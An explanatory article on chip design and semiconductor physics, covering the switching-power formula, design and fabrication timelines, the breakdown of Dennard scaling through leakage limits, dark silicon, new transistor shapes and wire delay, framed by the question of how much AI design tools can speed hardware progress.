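# AI-designed chips and the slowdown of semiconductor progress after Dennard scaling

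## How a chip computes, and how one is designed and made

A semiconductor chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries billions of microscopic switches, called transistors, and the metal wires that join them. For decades chips got better mainly because manufacturers made the transistors smaller. Until about 2005, smaller transistors also switched faster and used proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. That pattern then failed, and wires, voltage and heat became the main limits on chips. AI systems have since begun to help engineers write, lay out and check chip designs. Forecasters disagree about whether these systems will make hardware improve faster for a long time or only bring forward gains that physics limits anyway. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a chip uses power and how a company turns an idea into a working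 chip.

### Switches, wires and the clock

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. It lets current flow between two terminals when the voltage on a third, the control terminal, passes a level called the threshold voltage. A little current, called leakage, gets through even when the switch is off. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, a circuit whose output depends in a fixed way on its inputs. The supply voltage stands for 1 and zero volts stands for 0. A NAND gate, for instance, outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. A processor uses very large numbers of such gates to do everything from addition to running a neural network.

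Most of the energy goes into carrying the output of one gate to the inputs of others. The connecting wire and the gate inputs at its far end together act as a capacitor, which stores a small amount of electric charge. To change the wire from 0 to 1, the gate charges it to the supply voltage; to change it back, the gate drains the charge. Charging and draining both take time. Longer wires hold more charge, and the University of Cambridge's *Power Estimation Formula* treats the dominant part of the capacitance as proportional to wire length.

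A clock signal synchronizes the gates. Small memory cells called flip-flops sit between groups of gates, and each one stores a new bit when the clock ticks. The new values then pass through the gates and must settle before the next tick, so the slowest path on the chip, called the critical path, sets the highest usable clock frequency. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) gives the example of a critical path that takes 0.2 nanoseconds, which limits the clock to 5 GHz (five billion ticks a second) even with no margin for manufacturing variation.

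The power formula follows from the charging of the wires. As WPI's *Power Analysis and Optimization*, a set of course notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, explains, half the energy that goes into charging a capacitor turns to heat in the transistor that does the charging. The other half stays on the wire and turns to heat when the wire discharges. For a capacitance C and a supply voltage V, a full trip up and down costs C·V². Multiplying by the number of such trips per second gives

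P = a·C·V²·f

where P is the switching power in watts, C is the total capacitance in farads, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency in hertz, and a is the activity factor, the average fraction of clock cycles in which a wire charges up. The clock wire itself charges in every cycle, so its a is 1. For ordinary logic a is nearer 0.1, because most wires keep their value from one tick to the next.

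Harvey Mudd College's *Lecture 7* calculates the switching power of a chip with one billion transistors at 1 volt and 1 GHz. The logic has a capacitance of 27 nanofarads and an activity factor of 0.1. The memory has 171 nanofarads, but only 2% of it switches in a given cycle. Together, about 6.1 nanofarads are charged per cycle, which takes 6.1 watts. (The estimate excludes the wires between the transistors, so a real chip would draw more, and leakage adds another 0.86 watts.) At 0.7 volts and the same frequency, the switching power would fall to about 3 watts. Voltage matters more than anything else in the formula because it is squared, but transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage.

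Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Dennard scaling is the rule that when a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink together, power per unit of chip area stays constant. Both held for the same decades, so they are easy to confuse, but transistor counts kept rising after Dennard scaling failed.

### From specification to finished chip

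A new leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months, hundreds of engineers and well over $400 million, according to *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs processors. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of specialised chips, gives a typical timeline of about 18 months, but its count starts later, when engineers begin writing the detailed design, and ends when the first manufactured chips are switched on. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives one and a half to two years as typical for designing a specialised chip from scratch. Broadcom and OpenAI claim they finished designing theirs in nine months.

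A project begins with a specification of the chip's purpose, minimum speed, and maximum power draw and cost. Architects then divide the chip into blocks (arithmetic units, memories, and the links between them) and simulate different sizes and arrangements. The time this takes depends so much on how ambitious the product is that a typical figure would mean little.

Engineers next write the register-transfer level, or RTL, code that specifies what the logic does in each clock cycle. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the RTL in most large modern chips is custom work, and companies reuse or license the rest. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a list of gates and their connections, choosing each gate from a library of ready-made cells supplied by the foundry, the company that runs the factory. Floorplanning then fixes where the large blocks go, placement gives each of millions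 of cells a position, and routing draws the wires between them in a stack of ten to nineteen metal layers.

One pass through these steps can take about a day of computer time. *Epiphany-V* (2016) describes a chip of 1,024 small processors that went from RTL to finished layout in 18 to 30 hours on a single server bought in 2010. It estimates that the same work would take under eight hours with enough software licences and hardware. A day is probably optimistic for a leading-edge design now, because a chip made of many copies of one small core is an easy case and newer manufacturing processes impose many more layout rules. Most of the months spent on a design go into repeating the steps. When a path turns out too slow, or two blocks need more wires between them than will fit, engineers go back to the placement or even to the RTL and run the tools again.

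Verification, which means checking that the design meets its specification, starts with the first RTL and continues alongside the rest of the design work. Engineers simulate the design on millions of randomly generated inputs, and for critical parts they use software that proves a property holds for every possible input. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents in chip design, puts verification at over 60% of the design cycle, and Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of project effort. If fabrication and packaging take three to five of the 18 months in *Defying Moore*, about 13 to 15 months remain to get from RTL to finished layout. If the 60% refers to calendar time, which it may not, verification would take about eight or nine of those months.

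Designs are checked so heavily because a finished chip can't be patched the way software can. In a step called tape-out, the finished design goes to the factory, which uses it to make a set of masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer onto the silicon. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), the sequel to the earlier agent paper, estimates that a mask set for TSMC's 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million. (TSMC is the Taiwanese foundry that makes most leading-edge chips; "2-nanometre" names a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology, and no longer measures any length on the chip.) Mistakes still get through. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first manufactured chips, and 75% ran late. A vendor of design software sponsored the survey and respondents reported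 their own results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

After tape-out, most of the work is physical. According to a 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association account on EMSNow, making a wafer (the disc of silicon that holds many chips) takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Cutting it up, packaging the chips and testing them can add another six weeks. Wong and colleagues report that customers can save several weeks by paying for priority. This works because wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting in queues, according to EmbeddedRelated.

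When the first chips arrive, engineers check power, clock and reset, then try to run software. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) teaches students the same order. A stress test at high temperature usually takes 72 to 168 hours, but finding and fixing bugs takes far longer. Wong and colleagues say the first version rarely goes into production, and each corrected version needs new masks and another manufacturing run, which adds months. The last step is volume production. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that raising output and yield, the share of chips that work, takes around 24 weeks.

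Everything before tape-out is thinking and computing, which faster engineers or faster software could in principle shorten a great deal. Fabrication, packaging and stress tests are physical work, and debugging a returned chip is a mixture of the two. Wang divides the elapsed time of a project that runs as far as a qualified chip as follows: 15% for specification and RTL, 35% for verification, 20% for integration and physical checks, 20% for fabrication and assembly, and 10% for testing afterwards. He made these shares up to show how the arithmetic works, and they are not industry averages. With these shares, writing the RTL instantly would save at most 15% of the schedule. If every step before tape-out took no time, the remaining 30% would still limit the overall speed-up to a factor of about 3.3.

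### Power, performance and area

Engineers judge a design by its power, performance and area (PPA). Performance usually means clock frequency or operations per second. Area matters because fewer large chips fit on a wafer, so each one costs more.

Improving one of these usually worsens another, and the power formula shows why. Lowering the voltage saves power but slows the gates. A designer can recover the speed by adding hardware. UC Santa Cruz's *Low Power Design* gives figures for an old circuit that ran at 5 volts. Adding parallel hardware, so that each copy can run more slowly, allows 2.9 volts at the same total throughput. Power falls to 0.34 of the original, but area grows to 3.4 times. Pipelining, which splits the calculation into shorter stages with flip-flops between them, allows the same voltage and reduces power to 0.37 of the original with only 1.3 times the area. Pipelining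 is a much better trade-off here, and much of a designer's skill lies in finding others like it.

Single transistors involve the same tradeoff between speed and power. A low threshold voltage lets a transistor switch sooner but makes it leak more, so designers use fast, leaky cells on the critical path and slower ones elsewhere. Customers also have to divide the gains from a better manufacturing process between higher speed and lower power. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* advertises the N2P process as 18% faster than the earlier N3E at the same power, or as using 36% less power at the same speed.

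Some improvements require no trade-off. Shortening needlessly long wires in a layout, for example, cuts capacitance, which saves both power and time, and often area too. Real designs contain some inefficiency of this kind because no team has time to try every arrangement, and a better tool can remove it. Once it is gone, the design has reached one of the best combinations of PPA that its process and architecture allow, and improving one measure again means giving up some of another.

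### Level, growth rate and ceiling

A design tool could therefore help in different ways, which people who argue about AI and chips often conflate. Suppose, for illustration, that energy efficiency (operations per joule) doubles every two and a half years. It then improves 16-fold in a decade.

A tool that removes slack and makes every chip 10% more efficient provides a one-off gain. Efficiency still doubles every two and a half years, so after ten years it has risen 17.6-fold instead of 16-fold, and the industry stays about four months ahead of where it would have been. A tool that shortens the doubling time to two years raises the growth rate, and efficiency rises 32-fold in a decade.

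Suppose physics limits anything like present technology to a 100-fold improvement over today. The slower path reaches that limit in about 16.6 years and the faster one in 13.3, after which faster growth brings no further improvement. A different kind of transistor or a different way of computing might raise the limit.

The effect of shorter design projects depends on what limits progress. If design time holds back each new generation of chips, cutting it raises the growth rate of performance, provided each generation still has something left to gain. If designers are mostly waiting for the factory's next process, cutting design time makes each chip arrive some months earlier and changes little else. A tool can raise performance once, raise its growth rate or change its upper limit, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. It is an open question which of these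 effects the record of AI in chip design supports.

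## Why shrinking transistors stopped making them faster

Dennard scaling is named after Robert Dennard, who described it with five colleagues at IBM in a 1974 paper, *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance*, 2011). A MOSFET is the kind of transistor used in nearly all digital chips. Current flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, sits on a thin insulator above the channel and controls the current. Deriving Dennard scaling takes only a few lines of algebra but depends on an assumption about voltage that later failed.

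### Deriving the rule

Suppose engineers divide every length in the transistor (channel length, channel width and insulator thickness) by a factor k, and divide the supply and threshold voltages by k too. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same, so electrons in the channel move much as they did before.

1. The gate and the channel act as a capacitor. Its capacitance C is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k.
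2. The current through a transistor that is fully on is proportional to (W/L)·(1/t)·(V − Vt)², where W and L are the channel's width and length, t is the insulator's thickness, V is the supply voltage and Vt is the threshold voltage. W/L does not change, 1/t rises by k and the squared term falls by k², so the current falls by k.
3. The switching delay is the charge that has to move, C·V, divided by the current. The charge falls by k² and the current by k, so the delay falls by k and the clock can run k times as fast.
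4. Switching power is proportional to C·V²·f. For one transistor it changes by (1/k)·(1/k²)·k, which is 1/k².
5. In the same area there is now room for k² as many transistors, each with 1/k² of the power. Power per unit of area does not change.

Each manufacturing generation usually had a k of about 1.4, which doubles the number of transistors per unit of area. The clock then runs 1.4 times as fast, and the chip gives off no more heat than before. (The wires between transistors do not speed up this way, as the 1974 paper pointed out.) Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the energy saved per switching event exactly offsets the added energy from having more gates and switching them more often.

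Step 2 relies on an assumption that failed. V − Vt shrinks by k only if the threshold voltage, Vt, falls along with the supply voltage, V.

### The same shrink at a fixed voltage

If the supply voltage stays fixed, the capacitance still falls by a factor of k, but the V² term in the power formula no longer shrinks. The table compares one generation of shrinking under the 1974 rule with two ways of shrinking at a fixed voltage.

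| Change in one generation (k = 1.4) | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times faster | Voltage fixed, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Supply voltage | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

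If voltage stays fixed while clock speed rises, power density doubles every generation. Even at a constant clock speed, power density grows 1.4-fold, because twice as many transistors fit in the same area while the power each one uses falls by less than half.

According to the current formula in step 2, a transistor at fixed voltage could become k² times faster, with k³ times the power density. Small transistors speed up less than this. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) assume in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that speed rises only by k, because the stronger field that pulls electrons along the channel also comes with lower mobility and more stray resistance and capacitance. Under this assumption, power density grows as k², as shown in the middle column of figures above.

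Manufacturers never followed the 1974 rule exactly. Dennard and colleagues plotted the history of high-performance chips and found that supply voltage had fallen roughly with the square root of channel length, partly because the industry wanted to keep a 5-volt supply for as long as possible. A 1.4-fold shrink therefore came with a voltage cut of about 1.2-fold. By the power formula, power density was already growing about 1.4-fold per generation when the clock kept pace with the transistors, but early chips ran cool enough to absorb the increase. Voltage had lagged behind the rule for a long time before it nearly stopped falling, so the usual account, in which Dennard scaling held until about 2005 and then broke, is a little too simple.

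### Where the 60 millivolts come from

A transistor that is off blocks current with an energy barrier between the source and the drain. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, so a few always have enough to cross the barrier. Their number is proportional to exp(−E/(k_B·T)), where E is the height of the barrier, T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant (unrelated to the scaling factor k).

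Lowering the gate voltage by some amount ΔV raises the barrier by at most q·ΔV, where q is the charge of an electron. Cutting the current tenfold therefore takes at least

ΔV = (k_B·T/q)·ln 10

At room temperature (300 kelvin), k_B·T/q is 25.9 millivolts and ln 10 is 2.30, so their product is about 60 millivolts. The formula does not include the transistor's size, shape or material.

The gate of a switched-off transistor sits at zero volts, so the threshold voltage determines how far the gate is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold voltage by 60 millivolts raises the off-state current about tenfold, even in an ideal transistor. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, the off-state current is 100,000 times smaller than the current at the threshold. One generation of scaling by the 1974 rule lowers the threshold to 0.21 volts and raises leakage about 27-fold. After a second generation, leakage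 is nearly 300 times its original level. The 1974 paper noted that this part of a transistor's behaviour does not scale, but it hardly mattered at the high thresholds of the time.

Chips run hot, and at 100 °C the minimum voltage needed to change leakage tenfold is 74 millivolts instead of 60. Real transistors need more than this because the gate only partly controls the barrier. Dennard and colleagues put the figure at about 100 millivolts of threshold voltage at high operating temperatures. At that rate, leakage in a transistor with a threshold of 0.3 volts is still a thousandth of the current at the threshold.

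Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes transistors much slower, because the current depends on V − Vt. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, cutting the supply from 1 volt to 0.7 reduces V − Vt from 0.7 to 0.4, and by the simple formula the current falls to a third. The charge to move falls only to 0.7 of what it was, so the delay roughly doubles.

By the 90-nanometre node, with a supply voltage of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage in hot chips had become a significant part of total power. Dennard and colleagues conclude that the threshold voltage had by then reached its optimum for that supply. Lowering both voltages further would have increased total power at the same performance, because the extra leakage would have outweighed the saving in switching power. This limit is a trade-off between leakage and switching power, and better transistors can shift it somewhat.

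Making transistors more uniform or cooling them could each save energy, but only once. Factories can't make every transistor alike, and the IBM researchers report a tenfold spread in leakage, equivalent to about 100 millivolts of threshold voltage. Designers have to allow for both the leakiest chips and the slowest ones. Without the spread, the model chip could do the same work at the same speed with half the energy. The 60-millivolt minimum is proportional to absolute temperature, so it falls to 44 at −50 °C. Test circuits that the researchers re-optimised for that temperature used about 2.5 times less energy per operation than ordinary ones at 100 °C, not counting the power for refrigeration.

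### The clock plateau

Mayberry (2007), in the Intel slides *CMOS is dead … Long live CMOS!*, credits about ten years of simple scaling with a tenfold rise in clock frequency. Faster transistors account for only part of that rise. Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, recalls that new generations arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and every two years later on. Five two-year generations, each with transistors 1.4 times faster, give a factor of 5.4. The rest came from design, as engineers pipelined processors more heavily, with fewer gates in each stage. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's joint forecast, assumed through its 2000 edition that clock frequency would double every generation, with a factor of 1.4 from faster transistors and another 1.4 from shorter stages. The gains from shorter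 stages were also bound to run out, since each stage has to contain some gates.

Then clock speeds stopped rising. According to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, an anonymous online history, Intel's processors reached roughly 2 GHz in August 2001 and 3.4 GHz by late 2004. Speeds were therefore growing about 18% a year, already slower than the 26% a year implied by a tenfold rise per decade. Had the tenfold pace continued from 2004, they would have reached 34 GHz in 2014 and 340 GHz in 2024. The fastest desktop processors today reach about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts.

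Intel cancelled two processor designs, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 over power consumption. Bohr, an Intel engineer, attributes the end of Dennard scaling to leakage, which Dennard's 1974 rule left out of the power budget. KubeDojo notes that Shekhar Borkar, also at Intel, warned in 1999 that power density would pass manageable limits. In 2007, after clock speeds had been flat for more than two years, the official roadmap finally added maximum power to its list of reasons why they would stop doubling.

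### More cores, and the forecast of dark silicon

Manufacturers could still fit twice as many transistors on a chip each generation, and they used them to add cores. A core is a complete processor, and several can share a chip. Suppose a designer replaces one core with two and lowers both voltage and frequency by 20%. By the power formula, each core then uses 0.8³, or 51%, of the original power. Together, the two cores use about as much power as the single core did and do 1.6 times the work, if the program can keep both busy.

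Dennard and colleagues estimated the gains from two more generations of shrinking, from 65 to 32 nanometres, with a modest cut in voltage. A chip could hold four times as many processors at the same total power, each about 32% faster, if manufacturers solved the problem of uneven thresholds. Under the 1974 rule, each processor would have been twice as fast as before.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have kept growing for decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would eventually have melted. That is right for a chip that runs all its transistors at ever higher speed, but after 2005 companies kept adding transistors and stopped raising clock speeds. Even at a constant clock speed, though, adding transistors can eventually push power past its limit. *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* (Hardavellas,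 2012) reports that transistor counts had risen tenfold over the preceding decade while supply voltage had dropped by only 30%. For a chip of the same area, tenfold density means that k is about 3.2, and the 1974 rule would have cut voltage by 68%. With a cut of 30%, switching power at an unchanged clock rises by a factor of 10 × 0.32 × 0.49, or about 1.5.

If a chip reaches its power limit before it runs out of area, some of its transistors have to stay idle. Dark silicon is the fraction of a chip that has to be off at all times because of power limits, as defined in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013). *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) tried to forecast how many transistors would have to stay idle.

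The study combined three models. The first predicted how transistors would change over five generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres, with an optimistic version based on the 2010 ITRS roadmap and a conservative one based on Borkar's estimates. The second described the best available trade-offs between a core's speed, power and area. To build it, the researchers collected data on 152 real processors and fitted curves to the best of those made at 45 nanometres. The third predicted how fast a chip with many cores would run the twelve parallel test programs of the PARSEC suite, for designs resembling ordinary processors and designs resembling graphics chips. The baseline was Intel's four-core Nehalem, which ran at 3.2 GHz, no higher than the clock speed of Intel's chips in late 2004. The researchers gave every future chip the same core area (111 square millimetres) and the same power for its cores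 (125 watts), then added cores until the chip reached either limit or extra cores stopped making it faster.

With the optimistic transistors, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. The average speed-up by 2024 would be 7.9-fold with the optimistic transistors and 3.7-fold with the conservative ones, compared with 32-fold from doubling every generation. The "nearly 24-fold gap" in the abstract is the difference between 32 and 7.9; the ratio is about four.

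Power limits caused only part of the shortfall. Under Amdahl's law, a program that must run 5% of its work in sequence can never run more than 20 times faster, no matter how many cores share the rest. Even when the researchers gave the chip practically unlimited power, eight of the twelve programs gained no more than tenfold. The researchers also stopped adding cores once doubling their number improved performance by less than 10%, and they counted the leftover area as dark. So some of the silicon that "must be powered off", according to the abstract, was counted as dark because more cores would have added little performance. A ray-tracing program, which splits into thousands of independent pieces, did far better, with 4,864 cores and only 8% dark silicon at 8 nanometres. Neural networks probably resemble this case more than the average PARSEC program, since their matrix arithmetic also splits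 up well.

The conservative version of the transistor forecast was much more accurate on clock speeds than the version based on the industry roadmap. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues give the example of an Intel chip that ran at 3.06 GHz. With the roadmap's factors, it would run at 11.78 GHz at 8 nanometres, though they say nobody expected such efficiency. The conservative factors give 4.1 GHz, which is close to what manufacturers later sold. The speed-up forecast is harder to judge, because a fair test would need the same programs on chips of the same area and power, and companies have let power rise a great deal, especially in data centres.

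The forecast that chips would have half their area switched off has held up less well. Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) objected to it within months in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*. According to an article in Semiconductor Engineering, designers instead do more with smaller chips or chiplets (small chips that share a package) and make each function on the process that suits it best. A company that can't power a large area has little reason to pay for it. But the power limit behind the forecast was real, and it now shapes which circuits companies build.

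### Wrapping the gate around the channel

Changes to the transistor itself have also reduced leakage since 2005. The first problem was the insulator under the gate, which scaling had made so thin that electrons tunnelled through it, adding to the current that leaked across the barrier. At 45 nanometres, Intel replaced this insulator with a "high-k" material, which gives the gate the same control at a greater thickness, and made the gate of metal. According to slides by Stefan Rusu, the benefit was over 20% more current, or over five times less leakage between source and drain. At 100 millivolts per factor of ten in leakage, a fivefold cut allows the threshold voltage to be about 70 millivolts lower, which is a useful but one-time gain.

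A thinner or better insulator helps less and less, because the electrons flow slightly below the surface of the silicon. In one simulation by Dennard and colleagues, the insulator was electrically equivalent to half a nanometre of silicon dioxide. The leaking electrons were on average 1.35 nanometres below the surface, which had the same effect as another 0.45 nanometres of silicon dioxide. Even a perfect insulator could only about halve the effective distance between the gate and the electrons. The IBM researchers concluded that transistors would ultimately need gates on both sides of the channel or all around it.

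In a flat transistor, the gate acts on the channel only from above, while the drain's voltage, acting from the side, lowers the barrier that blocks current. The shorter the channel, the stronger the drain's influence and the more current leaks. A FinFET reduces this leakage by making the channel a thin upright fin, with the gate covering three of its sides. Intel brought FinFETs to market at 22 nanometres in 2012, the node at which the ITRS had expected them. A gate-all-around transistor runs the current through thin horizontal sheets of silicon, with gate material on all four sides of each sheet. Samsung introduced this design with its 3-nanometre process in 2022, and TSMC followed with its 2-nanometre process.

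Both designs bring a transistor closer to the ideal of 60 millivolts per factor of ten at room temperature, but they can't go below it, because the limit comes from the energies of the electrons and not from the shape of the gate. On a hot chip, the ideal is 74 millivolts, compared with the 100 reported in 2006. Keeping leakage a factor of 1,000 below the current at the threshold takes a threshold of 300 millivolts at the 2006 figure and about 220 at the ideal, so a better gate shape can lower the threshold by at most about 80 millivolts. Manufacturers have used part of the improvement to shorten channels at the same leakage instead of lowering the voltage. Getting below the limit at a given temperature would require a switch that doesn't rely on electrons climbing over a barrier.

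Supply voltages have fallen much less than the 1974 scaling rule called for. At the 90-nanometre node, some twenty years ago, the supply was 1 to 1.2 volts. Leading-edge logic now runs at a nominal 0.7 to 0.75 volts or so, and desktop processors go above 1 volt for their highest clock speeds. Just five generations of the rule, starting from 1.1 volts, would have brought the supply down to about 0.2 volts. Even an ideal transistor in a hot chip needs a higher threshold voltage than that to cut leakage a thousandfold.

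## Wires: the trade-off between size, delay and power

Leakage keeps the supply voltage from falling much further, so the obvious term left to reduce in the power formula is capacitance, much of which is in the chip's wires. Wires also add delay. A smaller transistor switches faster, but a thinner wire is slower unless it also gets shorter, and even then it is hardly faster than before. Engineers can recover much of the lost speed, but only by using more area or power.

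### Resistance, capacitance and delay

A wire of length L, width W and thickness T has a resistance of

R = ρ·L/(W·T)

where ρ, the resistivity, is a property of the metal. Ho, Mai and Horowitz (2001), in *The Future of Wires*, give 2.2 microohm-centimetres for thin films of copper and 3.3 for aluminium, which copper was then replacing.

The wire and its neighbours also act as the plates of a capacitor. Capacitance per unit length depends on proportions, such as the ratio of the wire's height to the gap beside it, so it stays the same when every dimension shrinks by the same factor. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found values of about 2 picofarads per centimetre in the industry's roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. (This is Anson Ho; Ron Ho wrote the 2001 paper.) The 2022 roadmap projected no improvement over the following 15 years.

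To switch the far end of a wire, a gate has to push charge through the wire's resistance, R. The charge is spread along the wire, so on average it passes through only about half of that resistance, and the delay is roughly half of R times C, where C is the wire's capacitance. Both R and C are proportional to length, so a wire twice as long takes four times as long to switch.

A copper wire 1 millimetre long, 100 nanometres wide and 200 nanometres thick has a resistance of 1,100 ohms and a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads. Its delay is about 110 picoseconds, a little over half a clock cycle at 5 GHz. If a new process halves the width and thickness but the chip stays the same size, the wire still has to cover 1 millimetre. Its cross-section falls to a quarter, so its resistance rises to 4,400 ohms. The capacitance does not change, so the delay rises to 440 picoseconds, more than two cycles.

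A local wire, which joins neighbouring gates, shrinks in length too. Halving all three dimensions doubles its resistance and halves its capacitance, so its delay stays the same. Under Dennard scaling, the gates at either end would become twice as fast, so the wire's delay would take up twice as large a share of the clock cycle. This hardly mattered for a long time because the delay was so short. A wire 0.1 millimetres long with the original cross-section has a delay of about 1 picosecond.

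Ho, Mai and Horowitz projected the delay of wires within a block and wires of fixed length from the 180-nanometre generation down to 35 nanometres, under optimistic and conservative assumptions about metals and insulators. Real wires do somewhat better than the simple calculation because manufacturers shrank their width faster than their height, making them taller than they were wide. Under the optimistic assumptions, the wires within a block of 50,000 gates keep pace with the gates until the 50-nanometre generation. Under the conservative assumptions, their delay relative to gate delay grows fourfold, but gates would have become about five times faster over the same span, so the wires still get slightly faster in absolute terms. The delay of fixed-length wires relative to gate delay roughly doubles with each generation under either set of assumptions.

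At the time, some researchers were predicting the end of conventional wiring, while others denied that there was a wire problem at all. The 2001 paper explains how the same technology could lead to both views. When a company shrinks an existing design, the wires get shorter too and cause little trouble. But companies usually use the extra transistors to build a bigger design instead, and some of its wires have to cross all of it.

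### Copper in very narrow wires

The formula for resistance treats ρ as a constant, but ρ rises in narrow wires. Electrons in copper travel about 40 nanometres on average between collisions. In a wire not much wider than that, many of them first hit the walls or the boundaries between the metal's crystal grains, losing some forward motion with each collision. Ho, Mai and Horowitz expected this effect to reach about 10%, but it turned out much larger. Semiconductor Digest reports that below a width of 100 nanometres such scattering matters more than the bulk behaviour of the metal, and cites work by Gerald Lopez and coworkers at Georgia Tech in which resistivity rose exponentially as wires narrowed.

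Copper also needs a lining, or barrier, that stops its atoms from drifting into the insulator. The barrier conducts poorly, and manufacturers can't thin it indefinitely. In a wire 20 nanometres wide and 40 thick, a 2-nanometre barrier on both sides and the bottom occupies 24% of the cross-section.

These effects have made local wires a problem as well. Even at the old resistivity and without a barrier, a wire 0.1 millimetres long with a cross-section of 20 by 40 nanometres has a delay of about 27 picoseconds, or 14% of a cycle at 5 GHz. Scattering and the barrier multiply that delay. Copper's resistance drops almost tenfold between room temperature and 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cooling would therefore help a great deal, but the refrigerator also uses power.

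### What faster wires cost

The simplest remedy is a wider wire. Doubling the width halves the resistance, while the capacitance rises by much less, because most of it lies between the wire's sides and its neighbours. But wider wires take up more area, so fewer fit side by side. Foundries compromise by making the wires in the upper metal layers wider and farther apart. In the 180-nanometre process that Ho, Mai and Horowitz describe, wires in the top layers are more than three times as far apart, centre to centre, as those in the lowest. Designers put long connections in the top layers and have to ration the space there.

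Repeaters help more with long wires. A repeater is a gate that only strengthens the signal and passes it on. Since delay grows with the square of length, dividing a wire into four equal pieces cuts the wire delay to a quarter, so the 440 picoseconds in the example become 110 plus the delay of the repeaters. Repeaters also let a long wire carry more data, because a second signal can start before the first has arrived. Ho, Mai and Horowitz put the gain in bandwidth for wires across the chip at almost tenfold.

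Repeaters use power and silicon area, and each one on a top-layer wire needs connections down through all the layers below and back up. Delay is lowest when the repeaters' input capacitance is 60% of the wire's capacitance. Designers who can accept 13% more delay can use fewer, smaller repeaters that add only a third as much capacitance, which reduces the total capacitance by 30%.

Even with repeaters, signals travel slowly along wires. The 2001 projections put the delay at about 55 picoseconds per millimetre at 180 nanometres and 80 at 35 nanometres, compared with 3.3 for light in a vacuum. The paper assumes a clock cycle of 16 gate delays. In one cycle, a signal could travel about 26 millimetres in the older process, which is more than the width of most chips, and about 3.5 millimetres in the newer one. A signal in the newer process would therefore need several cycles to cross a large chip,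 and architects have to plan for the wait.

Spacing wires further apart reduces their capacitance without changing their resistance. Magen, Kolodny and colleagues (2004) calculate in *Interconnect-Power Dissipation in a Microprocessor* that wider spacing can cut a wire's capacitance by up to 40%, with quickly diminishing returns. But wider spacing lowers density, so other wires have to run closer together or take a detour, and blocks may have to move apart, which lengthens the wires between them. The extra space is therefore best given to the wires that switch most often. *Power Saving in CMOS Processors by Optimal Wire Spacing* (2008) derives a rule that places each wire where the capacitances on its two sides balance, weighted by how often the signals switch, and reports the rule's use in a commercial high-end microprocessor.

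A better insulator would cut capacitance everywhere on the chip. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, has a dielectric constant (k) of about 4, and a vacuum has 1, so replacing silicon dioxide can reduce capacitance by at most a factor of about four. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu note that "low-k" insulators are often too brittle to withstand chip manufacturing.

### The energy of moving a bit

Each time a wire changes from 0 to 1 or back, it turns ½·C·V² of energy into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. One millimetre of wire has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads, so each change at 0.7 volts uses about 0.05 picojoules. Moving a 16-bit number over that millimetre takes about 0.8 picojoules if all 16 wires change. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a 16-bit floating-point operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, so moving the number more than about 0.2 millimetres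 uses more energy than the arithmetic. With random data, only half the wires change on average, which doubles the distance to 0.4 millimetres, still a small fraction of the width of a large AI chip, which is nearly 30 millimetres.

This calculation does not include resistance. A thinner wire is slower but uses about the same energy per bit. Adding repeaters makes a wire faster but increases the energy per bit.

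Magen and colleagues analysed how much power goes into wires in a low-power Intel processor with 77 million transistors, from the 130-nanometre generation. They simulated 32 stress tests to find out how often each signal switched. Excluding the main clock grid, wires accounted for over half of the switching power, gate inputs for 34% and other parts of the transistors for the rest. About 10% of the connections used 90% of the power. Clock wiring made up only about 1% of the connections but, counting the gates it drives, used about 40% of the power. These results come from one chip that is over twenty years old, and the analysis excluded its large second-level cache. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu think the share of power used by wires has probably grown since. This is consistent with the fact that the capacitance of transistors has fallen with each generation, while that of a millimetre of wire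 has not.

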